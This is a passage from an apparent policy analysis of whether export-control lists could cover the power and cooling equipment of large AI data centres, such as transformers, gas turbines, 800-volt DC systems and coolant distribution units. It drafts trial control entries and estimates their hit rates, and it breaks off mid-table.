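Manufacturers' customer lists show the same mix. South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric had an $8.5 billion order backlog in June 2026 and attributes surging demand partly to AI projects. But ZDNet Korea's *AI 붐 탄 K-전력기기, 3분기 누적 수주만 30조* (2025) reports that the manufacturer's largest customer was Saudi Arabia's electricity company. Two American energy companies, Xcel and NextEra, each provided more than 5% of its revenue.

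A Wassenaar entry for transformers would immediately face the objection of foreign availability. China, the largest producing country, is outside Wassenaar, and one Chinese maker, Hainan Jinpan, more than quadrupled its new data-centre orders in the first half of 2026. Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, has factories in Germany, Sweden, Finland, Spain, Asia and South America, and is building another in the United States. Korea's four main makers of electrical equipment together had more than 30 trillion won (about $20 billion) of undelivered orders in late 2025.

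### Gas turbines

The Abilene data center campus has its own gas-fired power plant as well as a grid connection. Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* reports an application to permit ten turbines, costing up to $500 million. Crusoe installed five GE Vernova LM2500XPRESS turbines and several Titan 350s from Solar Turbines, with a combined capacity of about 360 megawatts. Each GE turbine produces 36.8 megawatts, according to Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale*. If the other five of the ten are Titans, each produces about 35 megawatts.

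The LM2500 is an aeroderivative turbine, meaning its design comes from a jet engine. Aeroderivatives start quickly, so utilities buy them to meet peaks in demand, and oil companies use them to drive compressors. The marine version of the LM2500 propels many warships. The turbines at Abilene exceed the power threshold in Wassenaar's marine entry but are unlisted because they are on land.

Crusoe's choice of turbine was unusual for a plant that may eventually generate more than a gigawatt. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists a second phase of 1,398 megawatts. Utilities normally build plants of that size with much larger turbines in a combined cycle, which uses the exhaust heat to make steam and generate more electricity. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that waits for combined-cycle turbines had grown to as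 long as seven years. The choice therefore reflects a shortage, and AI developers may return to larger turbines when manufacturers can meet demand.

Crusoe described the turbines as backup in place of diesel generators, while Cleanview thinks they may first serve as the main supply for training. If licence applicants had to state only the intended use, they could truthfully describe the same turbine as either backup or the main supply.

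One argument for listing gas turbines is that a few companies dominate the market. Jaffe (2026) puts the order backlogs at 116 gigawatts for GE Vernova of the United States, 69 for Siemens Energy of Germany and 35 for the large turbines of Japan's Mitsubishi. All three countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so foreign availability is a weaker objection than it is for transformers. But a buyer who was refused a turbine could still install rows of gas-fired piston engines, which many more companies make.

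The three backlogs total 220 gigawatts. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, or 7 to 12% of that total. This comparison is rough because some sites will use piston engines or turbines from smaller makers, and some plants are already running. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that data-centre operators make up about 20% of the roughly 100 buyers of GE Vernova's gas equipment. Neither figure suggests that data-centre operators are the typical customer.

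An entry for turbines would also miss facilities that rely on the grid, which the IEA says is the preferred power source for most data centres. Export controls apply only when equipment crosses a border. Abilene is an American site with turbines from American companies, so the entry would probably have covered few or none of its turbines.

### Batteries and rapid load swings

When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. At Abilene's March 2026 capacity, a swing of that size would be more than 200 megawatts, as if a medium-sized power station kept switching on and off.

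Capacitors in the racks smooth the fastest changes in power. Each 18.3-kilowatt power supply in one of Nvidia's newer designs stores 1,200 joules, enough to replace half its power for about an eighth of a second. Batteries cover longer gaps. The 20-kilowatt battery units in the same design run for 60 seconds, so each must deliver a third of a kilowatt-hour.

Power divided by stored energy is a control parameter that, like energy per kilogram, doesn't change when a buyer splits an order. Nvidia's battery unit delivers about 60 kilowatts per kilowatt-hour. The largest grid battery that Hitachi Energy has supplied delivers 750 megawatts for two hours, or 0.5 kilowatts per kilowatt-hour. A threshold of 20 kilowatts per kilowatt-hour would easily separate the two and exempt nearly all grid storage.

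However, hybrid cars and trams that recover energy when they brake also need batteries that deliver high power from a small store of energy. Some UPS batteries for hospitals would come close to the threshold, depending on how long they have to run. Capacitors far exceed it in almost any use, so a workable entry would have to exclude them or set a separate limit for them.

AI developers could also avoid the threshold by buying larger batteries than they need. Many want larger ones anyway, and these look the same as a utility's. R&D World reports plans for a large battery at Abilene to store surplus wind power, which takes hours. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030 and describes one operator's deal for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity.

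GE Vernova has signed its first agreement to supply a medium-voltage UPS to a large data-centre operator, according to ServerNews. Such a unit would protect a whole section of a site. Its voltage would distinguish it from a hospital's 480-volt unit, but not from the medium-voltage systems that chip factories already buy to protect their production lines.

### Direct current at 800 volts

Nvidia plans to supply racks with direct current at 800 volts because 54 volts requires very high currents. A 660-kilowatt load draws about 12,200 amperes at 54 volts but only 825 at 800 volts. The heat lost in a cable depends on the square of the current, so the same cable would lose about 220 times less heat at 800 volts. Nvidia also expects 800-volt direct current to need 45% less copper along a row of racks than 415-volt alternating current.

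Huntington and Tu describe three ways to introduce it:

| Equipment | Output | What it does | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rack | 660 kW | Supplies one or two neighbouring racks | Production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Power centre | Up to 2 MW | Supplies a row or cluster | From the third quarter of 2027 |
| Power block | About 4.8 MW | Converts medium-voltage power for part of a hall | Still in development |

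None of this equipment could have supplied Abilene's 421 megawatts in March 2026, because the power rack had not yet entered production. Alternating current remains Nvidia's default, and Huntington and Tu expect the two systems to coexist. An entry limited to 800-volt equipment would therefore miss the equipment in existing facilities and in many new ones.

Nvidia acknowledges that the electric-vehicle and solar industries already use 800-volt direct current. Some ships also distribute direct current at similar voltages. Electrolysis plants that make hydrogen use rectifiers of several megawatts, and chargers for electric lorries can exceed a megawatt. Nvidia's engineers drew on car charging for their rack connectors.

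Google, Meta and Microsoft have a rival design with one conductor at +400 volts and the other at −400 volts. Converge Digest's *Google pushes 1 MW AI rack power architecture and liquid cooling blueprint* says the companies want to use the mature supply chain for electric vehicles. The voltage is 800 between the two conductors but only 400 between either one and the ground. A control list entry would have to specify which voltage to measure, or exporters could classify the same equipment differently.

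Rack supplies are more distinctive in their power density. Nvidia's current 110-kilowatt shelf is three rack units (about 13 centimetres) high, which gives 37 kilowatts per rack unit. Huntington and Tu expect the next generation to reach 55 kilowatts per rack unit, which would be about 3.2 kilowatts per litre in a shelf 80 centimetres deep. A factory with plenty of floor space has little reason to pay for such compact equipment.

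Car makers also have reason to want compact power equipment, and the inverters that drive electric cars' motors are typically several times as compact as power supplies for AI racks. An entry could exclude these inverters by requiring a direct-current output and a transformer that isolates the output from the grid. However, charger makers use similar isolated modules and also want them to be small. Power per litre is a better candidate than voltage, but it would separate AI racks from factories and utilities much more reliably than from charging stations.

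### Solid-state transformers

An ordinary transformer is large partly because the grid's frequency is low. For a given voltage, number of turns and magnetic field, the cross-section of its iron core is inversely proportional to the frequency. Raising the frequency from 50 to 10,000 Hz could in theory make the core's cross-section 200 times smaller. The actual reduction is smaller because core materials for high frequencies can't carry as strong a magnetic field.

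A solid-state transformer (SST) uses semiconductor switches to convert the grid's alternating current to direct current and then to high-frequency alternating current. It passes that current through a transformer, which can be small because the frequency is high. For an AI facility, a final stage converts the output to 800-volt direct current, so one machine can replace a conventional transformer and a rectifier.

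Solid-state transformer (SST) technology is still developing, and there are few installations. Taiwan's Delta Electronics told Reuters that one small data centre uses its SSTs, and ServerNews reports that a large operator has ordered a 6-megawatt outdoor unit from GE Vernova. Huntington and Tu say that most commercial products accept inputs of about 15 kilovolts, less than half the 34.5 kilovolts common at large AI sites. They expect the next generation around 2029. UBS nevertheless forecasts that SSTs will reach a 40% share in 2030, according to Cyprus Mail.

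A list entry could describe a solid-state transformer (SST) by its medium-voltage input, high-frequency internal transformer and direct-current output. This description would exclude every conventional transformer. Few utilities buy SSTs today, so the entry would cause little disruption at first.

Solid-state transformers (SSTs) also have markets outside AI facilities. SP Energy Networks' *LV Engine Solid State Transformer* is a detailed design for a British electricity network. Charging stations and electrolysis plants could use the same conversion from medium-voltage alternating current to direct current. If SSTs become cheap, utilities may adopt them widely, and a control-list entry that once covered mostly AI orders would start to cover ordinary grid trade. UBS expects Chinese companies to gain market share, so foreign availability would also become a problem.

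The EU's new control on high-voltage silicon carbide switches doesn't solve the problem, because power equipment for AI data centers can use switches rated below the control's 5,000-volt threshold. Electronic Design's *Novel Solid-State Transformer Supports 800-V DC Power in AI Data Centers* describes a 250-kilowatt demonstration unit with switches rated at 3,300 and 1,200 volts. Designers can reach a higher input voltage by connecting more modules in series instead of using higher-rated switches.

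### Do AI power supplies meet NSG 3.A.5?

Entry 3.A.5, for direct-current supplies, has a 500-ampere threshold, which corresponds to 400 kilowatts at 800 volts. The table compares Nvidia's designs with that threshold, the 100-volt minimum and the 0.1% stability condition.

| Supply | Voltage | Current | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf inside a rack, 110 kW | 54 V (fails) | 2,040 A | No |
| One shelf in the power rack, 110 kW | 800 V | 137 A (fails) | No |
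| Whole power rack, 660 kW | 800 V | 825 A in total | Depends on stability and on whether the shelves count as one supply |
| Power centre, 2 MW | 800 V | 2,500 A | Depends on stability |
| Power block, 4.8 MW | 800 V | 6,000 A | Depends on stability |

The power rack is difficult to classify because its shelves share no busbar and feed separate cables, each rated at only 125 amperes. An exporter could reasonably treat it as six unlisted supplies in one cabinet. The power centre and power block are harder to treat this way because their combined outputs are much larger.

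Their status therefore depends on stability, which for an 800-volt supply means a drift of less than 0.8 volts over eight hours. Huntington and Tu give no such figure and list voltage regulation among the requirements that companies are still defining. A data sheet from ABB Power Conversion for a small 12-volt computing supply allows a total variation of 3% either way, which at 800 volts would be 24 volts. That figure combines the effects of load, temperature and ageing, so the same supply might drift much less over eight hours at constant load.

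AI racks don't seem to need such a steady supply. Renesas' *Power Architecture Evolution Data Centers* describes a converter that divides 800 volts by a fixed 16 without correcting its output, so a 1% drift in the input causes a 1% drift in the output, and later stages near the chips compensate. Designers may also let the voltage fall slightly as the current rises, so that supplies connected in parallel share the load. Open Compute Project's *Open Rack V3 48V PSU Specification* has a section on this "droop". A 1% droop between light and full load would lower a power centre's voltage by 8 volts, ten times the limit.

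The entry doesn't specify whether the load must stay constant during the stability test. Most AI supplies would probably fail if the load varies, but a well-made supply could pass at constant load, because ordinary voltage references can drift by less than 0.05% when the temperature changes by ten degrees. A maker of 800-volt power centres should therefore measure stability before exporting to a country for which a licence is needed.

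Output stability would still be a poor basis for controlling AI facilities. A manufacturer could take its product outside 3.A.5 by letting the output drift by 0.2%. AI chips would run just as well on the less stable supply, whereas capping a frequency converter at 599 Hz deprives some users of useful speed.

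## Cooling equipment for AI facilities

Nearly all the electricity that reaches a computer chip turns into heat. At Abilene's March 2026 capacity, the cooling system therefore had to remove about 421 megawatts of heat from the computers alone. Few other sites produce so much heat, but control-list entries apply to individual machines, and an AI facility gets most of its cooling from many fairly ordinary ones.

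### From the chip to the outside air

A cold plate is a block of metal, usually copper, with narrow channels inside. It sits on top of the chip, and coolant flowing through the channels carries the heat away. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the coolant in the company's Rubin servers enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. The coolant is three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol, a mild antifreeze that also keeps bacteria from growing. Quick-disconnect couplings join the server's hoses to the rack's pipes and seal themselves when a technician unplugs them.

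The coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet with pumps, filters, sensors and a heat exchanger. The exchanger passes the heat to a separate loop of facility water, so dirt from the building's pipework can't clog the cold plates. The facility water takes the heat outside, where the operator has a choice of equipment:

- a dry cooler, which is a large radiator with fans and can only cool water to slightly above the outdoor temperature;
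- a cooling tower, which evaporates some of the water to cool the rest further;
- a chiller, a refrigeration machine that can cool water well below the outdoor temperature.

Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI* (2025) gives typical numbers for a 2.5-megawatt hall with 16 racks of AI chips at 142 kilowatts each and 24 supporting racks at 10 kilowatts each. Liquid removes 77% of the heat and air removes the rest. If the liquid serves only the AI racks, it removes about 121 of the 142 kilowatts from each. One coolant distribution unit (CDU) can handle half the hall, with another as a spare, and two chillers can handle the whole hall, with a third as a spare. Newer racks draw more power, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for 227 kilowatts per rack. Rubin servers need no fans.

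### How much water 1 megawatt needs

The same formula applies to every loop in the chain:

heat = flow × density × specific heat × temperature rise

Water has a specific heat of about 4,190 joules, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree Celsius. A litre of water weighs about a kilogram, so each litre that warms by 10 degrees carries away about 41,900 joules. Removing 1 megawatt of heat, or 1,000,000 joules per second, takes 1,000,000 ÷ 41,900, or about 24 litres per second. At an ordinary speed of 2 metres per second, that flow fits through a pipe about 12 centimetres wide.

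Figures for real products agree closely. LiquidStack's *CDU-1MW Coolant Distribution Unit* (2026) lists 1,004 kilowatts for a flow of 25 litres per second and a 10-degree temperature rise. Kabbani's *Project Deschutes* (2025) describes a larger Google design that removes 2,000 kilowatts with about 32 litres per second, so its coolant must warm by about 15 degrees. For comparison, a BidNet Direct tender for a school's cooling system describes pumps that each send 49 litres per second through the loop to the cooling tower. The table assumes that this water warms by 5.5 degrees, a common figure for such loops.

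| Loop | Flow (litres per second) | Temperature rise | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 24 | 10 °C | 1,000 kW |
| LiquidStack CDU | 25 | 10 °C | 1,004 kW |
| Project Deschutes CDU | 32 | 15 °C (calculated) | 2,000 kW |
| School's cooling tower loop | 49 | 5.5 °C (assumed) | 1,100 kW |

The school's loop carries slightly more heat than the 1-megawatt AI loop and moves twice as much water. The formula has no term for the source of the heat, so a brewery or a plastics factory with the same flow and temperatures would give the same result. An inspector could work out a site's power use from the flow and the two temperatures, but could not tell what the power was for.

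The formula also shows how loosely makers can state capacity. LiquidStack advertises the same CDU at 1,350 kilowatts for a 13-degree rise, but the flow on its data sheet, 1.15 litres per minute per kilowatt at that rise, works out at only about 1,300 kilowatts. If a control threshold fell between the two figures, an exporter could classify the unit as either above or below it.

### Chillers, dry coolers and cooling towers

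Most chillers go to buyers other than data centres. The research firm BSRIA forecast total chiller sales of $11.6 billion for 2025, according to Refindustry's *BSRIA forecasts 3.7% growth for global AC market in 2025* (2025). Global Market Insights' *Data Center Chillers Market Size* (2026) puts sales to data centres that year at $2.6 billion, about 22% of that total. Refindustry also reports a lower estimate from MarketsandMarkets of $1.67 billion for 2026, about 14% of the 2025 total. Both shares are rough because the firms may define the market differently, and both include data centres that do no AI work.

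Data centres' share of chiller sales is probably rising. BSRIA calls them the main source of sales growth, and ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, reports that the manufacturer Carrier doubled its data-centre business in 2024 and again in 2025. But BSRIA also attributes growth to hospitals and tourism in Spain, and to district cooling in the United Arab Emirates, in which a central plant chills water and pipes it to many buildings.

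A capacity threshold would not separate data centres from other chiller buyers. MarketsandMarkets expects chillers of about 2.5 to 10.5 megawatts to dominate sales to data centres, but district cooling plants, airports and chemical works buy machines of the same size. A threshold of 2 megawatts would cover a district cooling plant's chillers but not those in Vertiv's hall, which each need a capacity of only about 1.3 megawatts.

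Supply temperature is no better a criterion, although low temperature works well for the cryogenic coolers that governments already list. Air conditioning in a hospital or office typically needs water at about 7 °C. AI chips can use much warmer water, across a wide range of temperatures. Two options in Vertiv's design supply coolant at 23.8 °C, compared with Nvidia's 45 °C. Upsite Technologies' *Major Changes to ASHRAE’s Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* lists standard classes of facility water with upper limits from 17 to 45 °C, and a further class above that. Operators could easily avoid an entry for chillers designed to supply warm water by using an ordinary chiller and warming its output with water that has already been through the building.

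Efficiency depends on the same temperatures. When it is 35 °C outside, a perfect chiller needs 0.10 joules of work to remove each joule of heat from water at 7 °C, but only 0.016 joules from water at 30 °C. An efficiency entry would therefore have to specify the outdoor and water temperatures for the test. It would still cover efficient chillers used outside AI facilities, since a hospital that runs its chillers all year also saves money by buying efficient ones. Makers might respond by exporting deliberately inefficient versions.

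Redundancy, the spare capacity that keeps a site running when a machine fails, is a property of the whole installation. The third chiller in Vertiv's system is identical to the other two, and the buyer could order it separately. Hospitals also need spare equipment, so redundancy alone does not distinguish an AI facility.

Compressor type may be the most promising property. Oil-free centrifugal chillers are selling especially fast because of data centres, according to Modern Building Services' *BSRIA reports sustained global cooling demand as market diverges*. These chillers usually have magnetic bearings, which an official could check for on a data sheet. But offices and hospitals also buy them because they are quiet and need little maintenance, and an AI facility could use oil-lubricated chillers instead with a modest increase in electricity use.

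An entry for chillers would also miss facilities that don't need them. Schneider Electric's *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* (2025) cools 3,456 AI chips with outdoor coolers that wet the incoming air in hot weather. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)*, a design for the same number of newer chips, uses chillers instead. Warmer coolant makes it easier to do without chillers. Suppose the coolant may enter the servers at 45 °C, the CDU needs facility water 4 degrees colder, and a dry cooler can bring water to within 8 degrees of the air temperature. The dry cooler is then enough until the outdoor temperature passes 33 °C. NVIDIA expects its design to need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year in some climates.

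Also listing dry coolers and cooling towers would bring even more ordinary trade under control. Supermicro's blueprint uses 1-megawatt cooling towers, which are small for a chemical plant. A tower of that size is little more than a fan, spray nozzles and plastic packing in a large box, and local firms in many countries can build one.

### Coolant distribution units

CDUs are much closer to being a product that only computer owners buy. In a forecast on Webull, the research firm Dell'Oro expected sales of liquid cooling for data centres to roughly double in 2025 to nearly $3 billion and reach about $7 billion by 2029. Much of this growth comes from AI facilities. Sales of all data-centre cooling equipment were nearly 50% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as operators installed liquid cooling for denser AI racks, according to Converge Digest's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

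Scientific supercomputers use the same cooling equipment as AI clusters. The Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Working Group has promoted liquid-cooled racks that can take parts from many makers (*Liquid Cooled Rack Spec Team*). Some ordinary servers also need cooling distribution units. IBM's *Cooling distribution unit suppliers* lists units of 120 and 150 kilowatts for water-cooled rack doors, which cool the air leaving the servers. A control threshold of 500 kilowatts would exempt these units and cover the 1,004-kilowatt LiquidStack model, but it would not separate a weather-forecasting supercomputer from an AI cluster.

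Any capacity threshold for coolant distribution units (CDUs) would need to specify the approach temperature, which is the difference in temperature between the facility water entering the CDU and the coolant leaving it for the servers. One model in Boyd's *CDU Comparison* can remove 550 kilowatts with a 4-degree approach or 1,100 kilowatts with an 8-degree approach. If an entry set a limit of 1,000 kilowatts without specifying the approach, Boyd could truthfully quote the lower figure and stay below the limit. Specifying the approach would solve that problem, but a buyer could still install two 900-kilowatt units in place of one 1.8-megawatt Supermicro unit.

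A limit on capacity per litre of cabinet would prevent that. Deschutes removes about half a kilowatt of heat per litre, and AI facilities have a reason to want compact units because space beside the racks is valuable. But a maker could stay below the limit by putting the same parts in a larger cabinet.

A small approach temperature helps AI facilities because each degree saved lets dry coolers work in weather one degree hotter. Deschutes has an approach of only 3 degrees, but district cooling companies often specify 1 or 2 degrees for their heat exchangers because every degree lost means pumping more water to their customers.

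Pressure does not clearly distinguish AI cooling equipment from ordinary building equipment. Deschutes can supply 80 to 90 pounds per square inch (about 5.5 to 6.2 bar) to push coolant round the server loop, where narrow channels resist the flow. That is more than twice the 2.3 bar or so that the school's chilled-water pumps provide, but pumps in tall buildings routinely supply 5.5 bar, which is enough to lift water 56 metres.

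Filtration is even easier to change. Yaroch and Miller's *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks* recommends filters of 5 to 25 micrometres for coolant with propylene glycol. Household water filters can be as fine. The guidelines also suggest starting a new system with coarser filters, such as 50 micrometres, to catch construction debris. A maker could therefore export a CDU with start-up filters and leave the customer to buy finer ones locally. The version of Deschutes described in Nidec's *Coolant Distribution Unit* adds a 0.2-micrometre filter for part of the flow, but drug companies also use filters of that grade to sterilise liquids.

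A competent pump maker could probably build a substitute coolant distribution unit (CDU). A CDU combines a plate heat exchanger, pumps, valves and sensors, and firms that connect buildings to district heating already assemble similar parts. To make CDUs, these firms would need cleaner assembly and controls that respond faster to changes in chip power. Their first units might be larger or fail more often, but this would matter less to a government building a secret facility than to a commercial operator.

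Google has made substitution easier by publishing the Deschutes specification and its qualification tests through the Open Compute Project, a group that shares hardware designs. Kabbani names eight companies that have shown prototypes. One of them, Envicool, is Chinese, so the foreign availability objection applies here too.

### Cold plates and connectors

A control threshold based on heat flux, the heat passing through each square centimetre, could also cover cold plates made for uses other than AI. Dell'Oro expects leading AI chips to exceed 4,000 watts by 2029. At 4,000 watts, a chip releasing its heat through 20 square centimetres would have a flux of 200 watts per square centimetre. Power modules for electric cars and high-power laser diodes can reach similar or higher values. Heat flux also describes the chip more than the cold plate. A cold plate has no heat flux when it is shipped,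 and the most it can handle depends on the coolant.

Thermal resistance, the temperature difference needed to move each watt, is a better measure of the plate itself:

maximum resistance = (permitted chip temperature − coolant temperature) ÷ power

Listing high-performance cold plates would raise an AI facility's electricity bill without preventing its operation, because a developer who couldn't buy them could use plates with higher thermal resistance and run chillers to compensate. Suppose a 4,000-watt chip can run at up to 85 °C. With coolant at 45 °C, the plate's thermal resistance can be no more than 40 ÷ 4,000 = 0.010 °C per watt. Chilling the coolant to 25 °C raises that limit by 50%, to 0.015 °C per watt.

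An ordinary machine shop can make a cold plate with channels a millimetre wide by milling them in copper and brazing on a lid. Channels a tenth of a millimetre wide need special tools, and a leak could ruin a server worth far more than the plate. This gives specialist makers an advantage, but they also supply makers of power electronics, whose cold plates require many of the same skills. Server makers usually fit cold plates at the factory, so the plates cross the border inside servers, whose chips are much easier to control.

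The coolant connectors between servers and racks are the most precisely defined part of the cooling system. Many follow the Open Compute Project's standard for universal quick disconnects (UQDs), which comes in four sizes, so an official could identify one with a gauge. However, CPC's *UQD v1 to UQD v2 OCP Specification Comparison* reports that version 2 of the standard defines dimensions that version 1 left open, and that its connectors lose 31 to 56% less pressure, depending on size. A control-list entry based on the version 1 dimensions might not cover version 2 connectors.

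UQDs are also easy to make and replace. CEJN's *UQD couplings* are made mainly of ordinary stainless steel and withstand 10 bar. Rapidaccu, a precision manufacturer, and FITOK also offer UQDs (*Liquid Cooling Universal Quick Disconnect UQD Series* describes FITOK's). One range in DigiKey's *Liquid Cooling Systems* belongs to a product family intended for electric-vehicle, renewable-energy and computing equipment. A facility without UQDs could use threaded fittings. Its technicians would have to drain a hose before removing a server, but the chips would still work.

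### Why the chemical-plant entries do not carry over

The Australia Group can single out equipment for chemical weapons by its materials because the chemicals corrode common metals. Coolant for AI facilities contains inhibitors that prevent corrosion. Yaroch and Miller describe a slightly alkaline liquid that normally runs at 40 to 60 °C, and accept copper, brass and common grades of stainless steel for the parts it touches. Heating systems and dairies use the same metals, so an entry for heat exchangers made of stainless steel or copper would also cover many of theirs.

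The guidelines also accept titanium and some high-nickel alloys, which do appear in the Australia Group entries. A titanium heat exchanger for a large coolant distribution unit (CDU) would still be unlisted because its heat transfer area would exceed the entry's 20-square-metre limit. Moving 1 megawatt across a 4-degree difference takes 50 square metres if each square metre transfers about 5,000 watts per degree, a reasonable figure for water on both sides of thin plates.

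Pumps have no such upper limit. The LiquidStack unit moves 90 cubic metres an hour, 150 times the Group's threshold for pumps without a shaft seal. If its pumps had no shaft seal, they would be off the list only because they are made of ordinary materials.

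## Trial entries and what they would catch

The three entries below, written in the style of the existing lists, illustrate how governments might list the power and cooling equipment of AI facilities.

An illustrative entry for transformers would cover power transformers with a continuous rating of 100 MVA or more. The rating is the highest load the transformer can carry continuously when fitted with all the cooling equipment it can accept.

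> Illustration: direct-current power systems
>
> Power systems with a direct-current output, having all of the following:
>
> a. an output of 700 to 900 V, measured between the two output conductors; and
>
> b. a combined continuous output of 500 kW or more from all the units in one cabinet.

> Illustration: coolant distribution units
>
> Coolant distribution units "designed for data centres" that can remove 1,000 kW or more of heat with an approach temperature of 4 °C.

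The transformer entry needs its note because one transformer can have several ratings. A unit that carries 60 MVA when its oil circulates unaided might carry 100 MVA with pumps and fans, so without the note a maker could avoid the control by shipping the fans separately. The entry would exempt a hospital's 3 MVA unit and cover the 300 MVA transformers of a very large AI facility, but it would also cover the transformers that supply a city.

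In the direct-current entry, measuring voltage between the conductors brings in the ±400 V design that Google, Meta and Microsoft prefer. Adding the units together makes Nvidia's power rack count as one 660 kW system rather than six small ones. The upper limit of 900 V exempts the converters of many grid batteries, which often run at higher voltages. The entry also excludes the 54 V power shelves in today's AI racks.

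The coolant entry would cover Google's 2,000 kW Deschutes design but not the Boyd model with two capacities, which would count as 550 kW because the entry fixes the approach temperature.

### What "designed for data centres" would do

The design clause in the coolant entry comes from the EU's list of November 2026, where it limits a control on chips of moderate computing power. According to the National Law Review, the EU's definition of a data centre includes the power and environmental-control facilities as well as the computers.

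An older EU law on cybersecurity has very similar wording. Its definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Data centre service*, includes "all the facilities and infrastructures for power distribution and environmental control". This breadth makes sense in a cybersecurity law, because a failed chiller can shut down a service just as an attack can. In an export control, it has an odd result. Because the cooling plant is part of the data centre, a coolant distribution unit designed for the plant counts as designed for a data centre, and so does a pump designed for the unit.

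The clause is fairly easy to apply to chips, because chipmakers develop and market different products for data centres and for home computers, and an official can see the difference in a catalogue. It is also fairly easy to apply to coolant distribution units, since few customers other than data centres want them. But a maker could rename its product an industrial cooling unit, sell a few to breweries, and argue that it designed the unit for both markets.

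A transformer has no such design purpose. Its drawings specify voltages, a rating, an impedance and a method of cooling, and none of these depends on what the customer does with the electricity. The clause would therefore mean whatever a licensing office decided it meant:

- If an office asked who ordered the design, it would list a transformer made for an AI facility and exempt an identical one made for a smelter. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), manufacturers custom-engineer many transformers, so the order would often name the site. The developer could avoid this by choosing a standard model or by having the local utility place the order.
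- If an office asked what the transformer was able to supply, it would list every large transformer.
- If an office required a design meant only for data centres, it would list almost none.

The clause also can't distinguish AI facilities from other data centres, since even a bank's server hall meets the EU's definition of a data centre. In the chip control, numerical limits on computing performance identify AI hardware and the design clause only narrows the result, but transformers and coolant units have no comparable measurement.

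### The three entries against the selection tests

| Test | Transformers | Direct-current systems | Coolant distribution units |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSG: significant for a nuclear explosive or uninspected fuel cycle | No | No | No |
| Wassenaar: major or key element of military capabilities | Very doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Both: possible to control | Yes, because they are huge and few firms make them | Partly, because car-charger makers have the skills | Partly, because many pump firms could assemble one |
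| Wassenaar: foreign availability | High | Moderate and probably rising | Moderate |
| Wassenaar: clear and objective specification | Yes | Yes, with its measurement rules | Only partly, because of the design clause |
| Wassenaar: already controlled by another regime | No | Some supplies, under NSG entry 3.A.5 | No |

All three entries fail the NSG's test at the first step, since AI facilities have no particular role in making nuclear weapons. Wassenaar's test is whether an item is a major or key element of a military capability, which fits an AI chip much better than a transformer that would work equally well in a steel mill. A government could argue that modern forces depend on AI, which depends on large facilities that need power and cooling, but that argument would also justify listing the concrete used to build the facilities.

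Foreign availability is the other serious obstacle to listing transformers. China makes about 60% of the world's transformers, according to an industry official quoted in Yicai Global's *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom*. Its makers already supply data centres, and People's Daily's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (2026) reports that some of their data-centre orders run through 2027. If a Wassenaar member refused an export licence, the buyer would often just buy from China.

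The transformer entry does best on the practical tests, because the rating is printed on the nameplate and a 100-tonne machine is too large to hide. But the entry would cover many transformers that it isn't meant to control.

### How to calculate the hit rate

The hit rate is the share of all shipments caught by an entry that go to large AI facilities. Suppose that in one year exporters send A shipments of a product to large AI facilities and O shipments to everyone else. The entry catches a share c of the first group, which is its coverage, and a share f of the second. It therefore catches A × c shipments to AI facilities and O × f others, so:

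hit rate = (A × c) ÷ (A × c + O × f)

The next table uses invented values of A = 200, O = 10,000 and c = 0.9. Only f changes.

| Share of other shipments caught (f) | AI shipments caught | Other shipments caught | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 3,000 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 180 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 0.018 | 180 | 180 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 180 | 100 | 64% |

Other buyers outnumber AI facilities by fifty to one in this example, so an entry that exempts 90% of ordinary trade still has a hit rate of only 15%. To reach 50%, it has to exempt more than 98% of that trade.

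Dividing the AI shipments caught by the others caught gives a more revealing version of the formula:

AI shipments per other shipment = (A ÷ O) × (c ÷ f)

A ÷ O depends on the market, so the drafter can change only c ÷ f, the share of AI shipments that meet the entry divided by the share of other shipments that do. If the two shares are equal, the entry does no better than picking shipments at random. Raising the threshold helps only if it excludes a larger share of the other shipments the entry catches than of the AI shipments it catches.

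### Estimates from published figures

Nobody publishes the number of shipments to large AI facilities, so a more realistic estimate has to combine related figures with assumptions. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, forecast American demand for electrical equipment in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), each equal to 1,000 MVA. They report shortages for individual products rather than total demand, but the total can be calculated when the shortage is also given as a percentage of demand. In their baseline forecast for 2030, the shortage of data-centre transformers is 4.7 GVA, or 40.2% of demand, so demand is 11.7 GVA. The same calculation gives 21.0 GVA for data-centre UPS and 15.4 GVA for electric-vehicle chargers. Subtracting every product with a known total leaves at most 590 GVA for ordinary transformers, about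 fifty times the figure for data-centre transformers.

That comparison probably makes data centres look too small. Electricity passes through several transformers on its way from a power station, and some that the model counts as grid equipment exist mainly to supply data centres. At the high end, data centres could be buying 40% of American power equipment by value in 2030. That share is an assumption, but a forecast in E&E News has their spending on power equipment, including switchgear as well as transformers, more than tripling by then, from $20 billion to $65 billion.

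The low and high cases in the table use these figures. Both assume that large AI facilities account for half of data-centre demand. The values of c and f are also assumptions, as are all the values in the rows for coolant units, for which there are no comparable figures.

| Entry and case | A | O | c | f | Hit rate |
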